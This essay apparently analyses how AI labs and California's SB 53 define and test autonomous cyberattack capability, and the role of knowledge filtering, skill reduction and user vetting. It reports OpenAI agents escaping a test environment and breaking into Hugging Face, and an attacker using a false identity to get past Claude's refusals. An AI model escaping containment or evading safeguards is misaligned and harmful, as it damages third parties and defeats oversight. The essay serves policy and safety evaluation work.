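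The baseline has changed too. Version 2.0 compared costs with those of an attacker using 2024 AI, while the later versions assume an attacker with no generative AI. A new model that only matched 2024 AI could therefore provide a lot of uplift by the later standard, though it would have provided none under version 2.0.

### OpenAI's high-level goal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical, and mentions automation in both. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

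A model can reach Critical in two ways as well. The first is being able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is being able to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

In biology, OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Only the Critical level covers a model working without people, which might run the whole process of making a biological threat through connected laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, OpenAI puts automation one level lower, at High, which makes sense because a model can run a command much more easily than it can handle cells.

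In the Frontier Model Forum's table, Microsoft's highest cyber level includes enabling "a well-resourced and expert actor" to develop and execute new strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI's second route to Critical involves nearly the same attack, but the model has to carry it out itself, including the planning and recovery, all of which the expert could do under Microsoft's definition.

The clause about a high-level goal therefore implicitly requires a model to plan, recover and adapt, but only when carrying out attacks. A specialised system at step 2 on the scale (competence in one domain) could meet it. The route through exploits may require even less, since a very good search program might qualify even if it couldn't plan its way through a network.

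In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the decision by the first route, saying that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This condition is looser than no human intervention, because a person could still step in occasionally. The explanation also leaves open whether Astra can run an attack when given only a goal.

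OpenAI states the more general premise elsewhere in the framework, under Long-range Autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a sequence of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction. This is only a "research category" and has no threshold, though a model that is High in any tracked area must have a report on safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI thought the threat models were too immature for stricter treatment. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disliked the change to a research category and argued that autonomy was emerging too fast for it.

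He seems to have been right about the priority. OpenAI warned in the framework that a model with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to manage every other risk. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A formal threshold might not have prevented this, since OpenAI had already seen warning signs and misjudged them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was revising the whole framework by August.

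### Anthropic's policy and California's law

Anthropic's older threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, covers the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Either helping an attacker or carrying out the attack itself would meet this threshold, so a model could reach it with or without much ability to plan.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new version. The model's *System Card* (2026) lists the policy's conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not about cybersecurity, which has a separate section. Yet Anthropic withheld the model from general release largely because of its hacking ability. It states that the policy didn't require this, so it made one of its most important decisions about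 cyber risk by judgement, without a threshold.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, separates the two kinds of danger more clearly than most company policies do. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. For biological and other weapons of mass destruction, the model must give expert-level assistance, while for cyberattacks it must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

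The cyber clause therefore does not cover an attack in which people closely direct a model, however much damage the attack does. The GTG-1002 campaign would be hard to classify at a larger scale, because Claude did most of the work but people checked it and made the main decisions. An attack by a novice who starts an agent and leaves it unattended is easier to classify, because he hardly supervises it even though he chose the crime.

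SB 53's cyber clause describes conduct without specifying how a model becomes capable of it. The requirement of generality comes from the law's scope, which covers models that developers train on broad data with very large amounts of computing power, design for "generality of output", and can adapt to many different tasks. A model trained only for intrusions would probably fall outside that scope, even if it could do exactly what the clause describes.

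### What each argument says to measure

The best test of a claim about uplift is a randomised trial with human participants. Rodriguez and colleagues list such uplift studies alongside tests of the model itself, which include knowledge quizzes, capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges.

Trials with people need many participants when success is rare. Suppose 5% of novices can complete an attack without AI and 10% can with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 430 people in each group. The wet-lab trial had 153 in total. Recruiting and training about 860 people takes months, and the models may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

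Supporting a claim about autonomous attacks requires testing the model on long tasks in systems it hasn't seen. Building a variety of these tests is slow, and AISI's hardened range alone took five months. Repeating a test takes much less work, and it is worth doing because a few failures are weak evidence that a model can't do the task. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

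The instructions also matter. AISI's were precise, so its tests leave open whether a model can work from a high-level goal. An evaluator could give the same agent a precise objective on one network and a vague one on a comparable network, then record where its choices went wrong. Counting how often a person restarted, corrected or redirected the agent would also help, because without that count it is hard to tell a system that attacks alone from one that needs occasional help.

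OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company linked recent gains particularly to models' ability to work longer on their own. If so, even a test of an isolated skill partly measures persistence, and a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model knows more about security.

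Tests of agents can also serve as evidence of uplift. When anyone can start an agent, a novice using it should succeed about as often as the agent does alone, so testers can estimate the novice's success rate without recruiting novices. RAND's agent test supports this inference for easy targets. Trials with people remain necessary where a user can help an agent succeed at a task it would fail alone, because testing only the agent would understate the danger.

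### A general score as an early warning

Cyber tests are slow to build, so evaluators would like a quick way to tell whether a model needs them. The Frontier Model Forum suggests looking first at the computing power used in training, then checking whether the model's general capability differs materially from a reference model's. Google DeepMind uses general benchmarks and factors such as model size to help decide whether an updated model needs another full assessment.

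When a developer trains a general-purpose model in much the same way as its predecessors, a large jump in its general benchmark score is a good reason to test it for hacking before release, because scores in very different subjects tend to rise together. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. The model later proved exceptionally good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

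A general score is much less useful for declaring a model safe. Specialised training could improve a model's attacks while barely changing its average score, and a better scaffold could improve them without changing the model. If Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was larger than its general lead, a general score would have understated the danger. A general score would also have overstated the danger from Gemini 3 Pro, whose broad lead didn't carry over to Irregular's attack scenarios.

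So a flat score doesn't justify skipping cyber tests, even though a rise can justify running them. Google DeepMind's procedure partly allows for this, because the company may also run light versions of its specific tests to confirm that an updated model is below a threshold.

### Filtering out knowledge

If a model would be dangerous because of what it knows, its developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a trained classifier to examine the flagged documents more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

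The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them this material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

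But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limitation of filtering as a safeguard against hacking, because an agent on a network can often recover at least some of the filtered knowledge by looking up an unfamiliar program's documentation, reading its code or experimenting on it.

Developers also have no obvious training data to filter out when the danger comes from a model's ability to plan and recover from errors. They could delete write-ups of old exploits, but no comparable set of documents teaches a model to notice that a command has failed, work out why and try something else. Models can practise that on almost any long task, including repairing ordinary software. Removing this ability would make a model safer but also much worse at the work customers pay for.

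The developer might be able to weaken only the skills peculiar to attacks, such as turning a crash into control of a program, and leave general troubleshooting alone. That would make an agent worse at breaking into systems, but an attacker with a stolen password might not need those skills.

### The attempt to weaken Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. It reported that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without changing its other capabilities. It also reported that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering, long-running tasks and financial analysis.

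If Anthropic had sharply cut Opus 4.7's attack skill while its programming improved, this would be good evidence that one can be reduced without the other. In the announcement, Anthropic didn't report how much skill the effort removed. It said only that Opus 4.7 was less advanced at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, which would be unsurprising anyway because Opus 4.7 was generally less capable.

Comparing the scores of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 also couldn't show whether the effort to reduce the newer model's hacking skill worked. Without that effort, Opus 4.7 might have been better at hacking than Opus 4.6, so an unchanged score could hide a real reduction, and a lower score could have other causes. An evaluator would need to compare two copies of Opus 4.7, one trained with the effort and one without, on both cyber tests and ordinary programming, and check whether a little further training brought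 the skill back.

As well as reducing the model's cyber skills, Anthropic added safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk cyber requests, and invited security professionals to apply to a verification programme for legitimate work. A company that was sure it had removed those skills would have less need for either measure, though using several layers of protection is sensible however confident it is in the first.

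### Restricting who can use the skill

Companies have since put more effort into controlling who can use their models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, with different safeguards. OpenAI restricts the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of users.

OpenAI also offers separate cyber models to approved customers. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only vetted security companies and researchers can use. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in its programme for authorised security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

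Where two products share one model, the attack skill is in both, and the safeguards only stop some users from reaching it. Such products therefore don't show that companies have separated attack skill from general skill. GPT-5.5-Cyber is a less clear case, because OpenAI called the updated version "more permissive and more capable", so it may have differed in skill as well as in which requests it would carry out.

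Defenders want the same skill that attackers do, so a company has a good commercial reason to keep it in the model even if it knows how to remove it. These products therefore don't show that separation is impossible either.

Vetting users doesn't require separating harmful skills from legitimate ones, so it suits skills that serve both attack and defence. Vetting also makes it harder to get past a model's refusals with a false identity, as GTG-1002 did. It does little to stop someone using an approved customer's stolen account, and it does nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can run. Google DeepMind warns that releasing or tampering with a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards.

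Vetting would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face either, because the agents were running inside OpenAI, with no customer to vet. OpenAI has since changed how it handles models before release. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should take place without live internet access, and that it monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. It also has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment to test the barriers. Constantin estimates the monitoring's computing overhead at about 20%.
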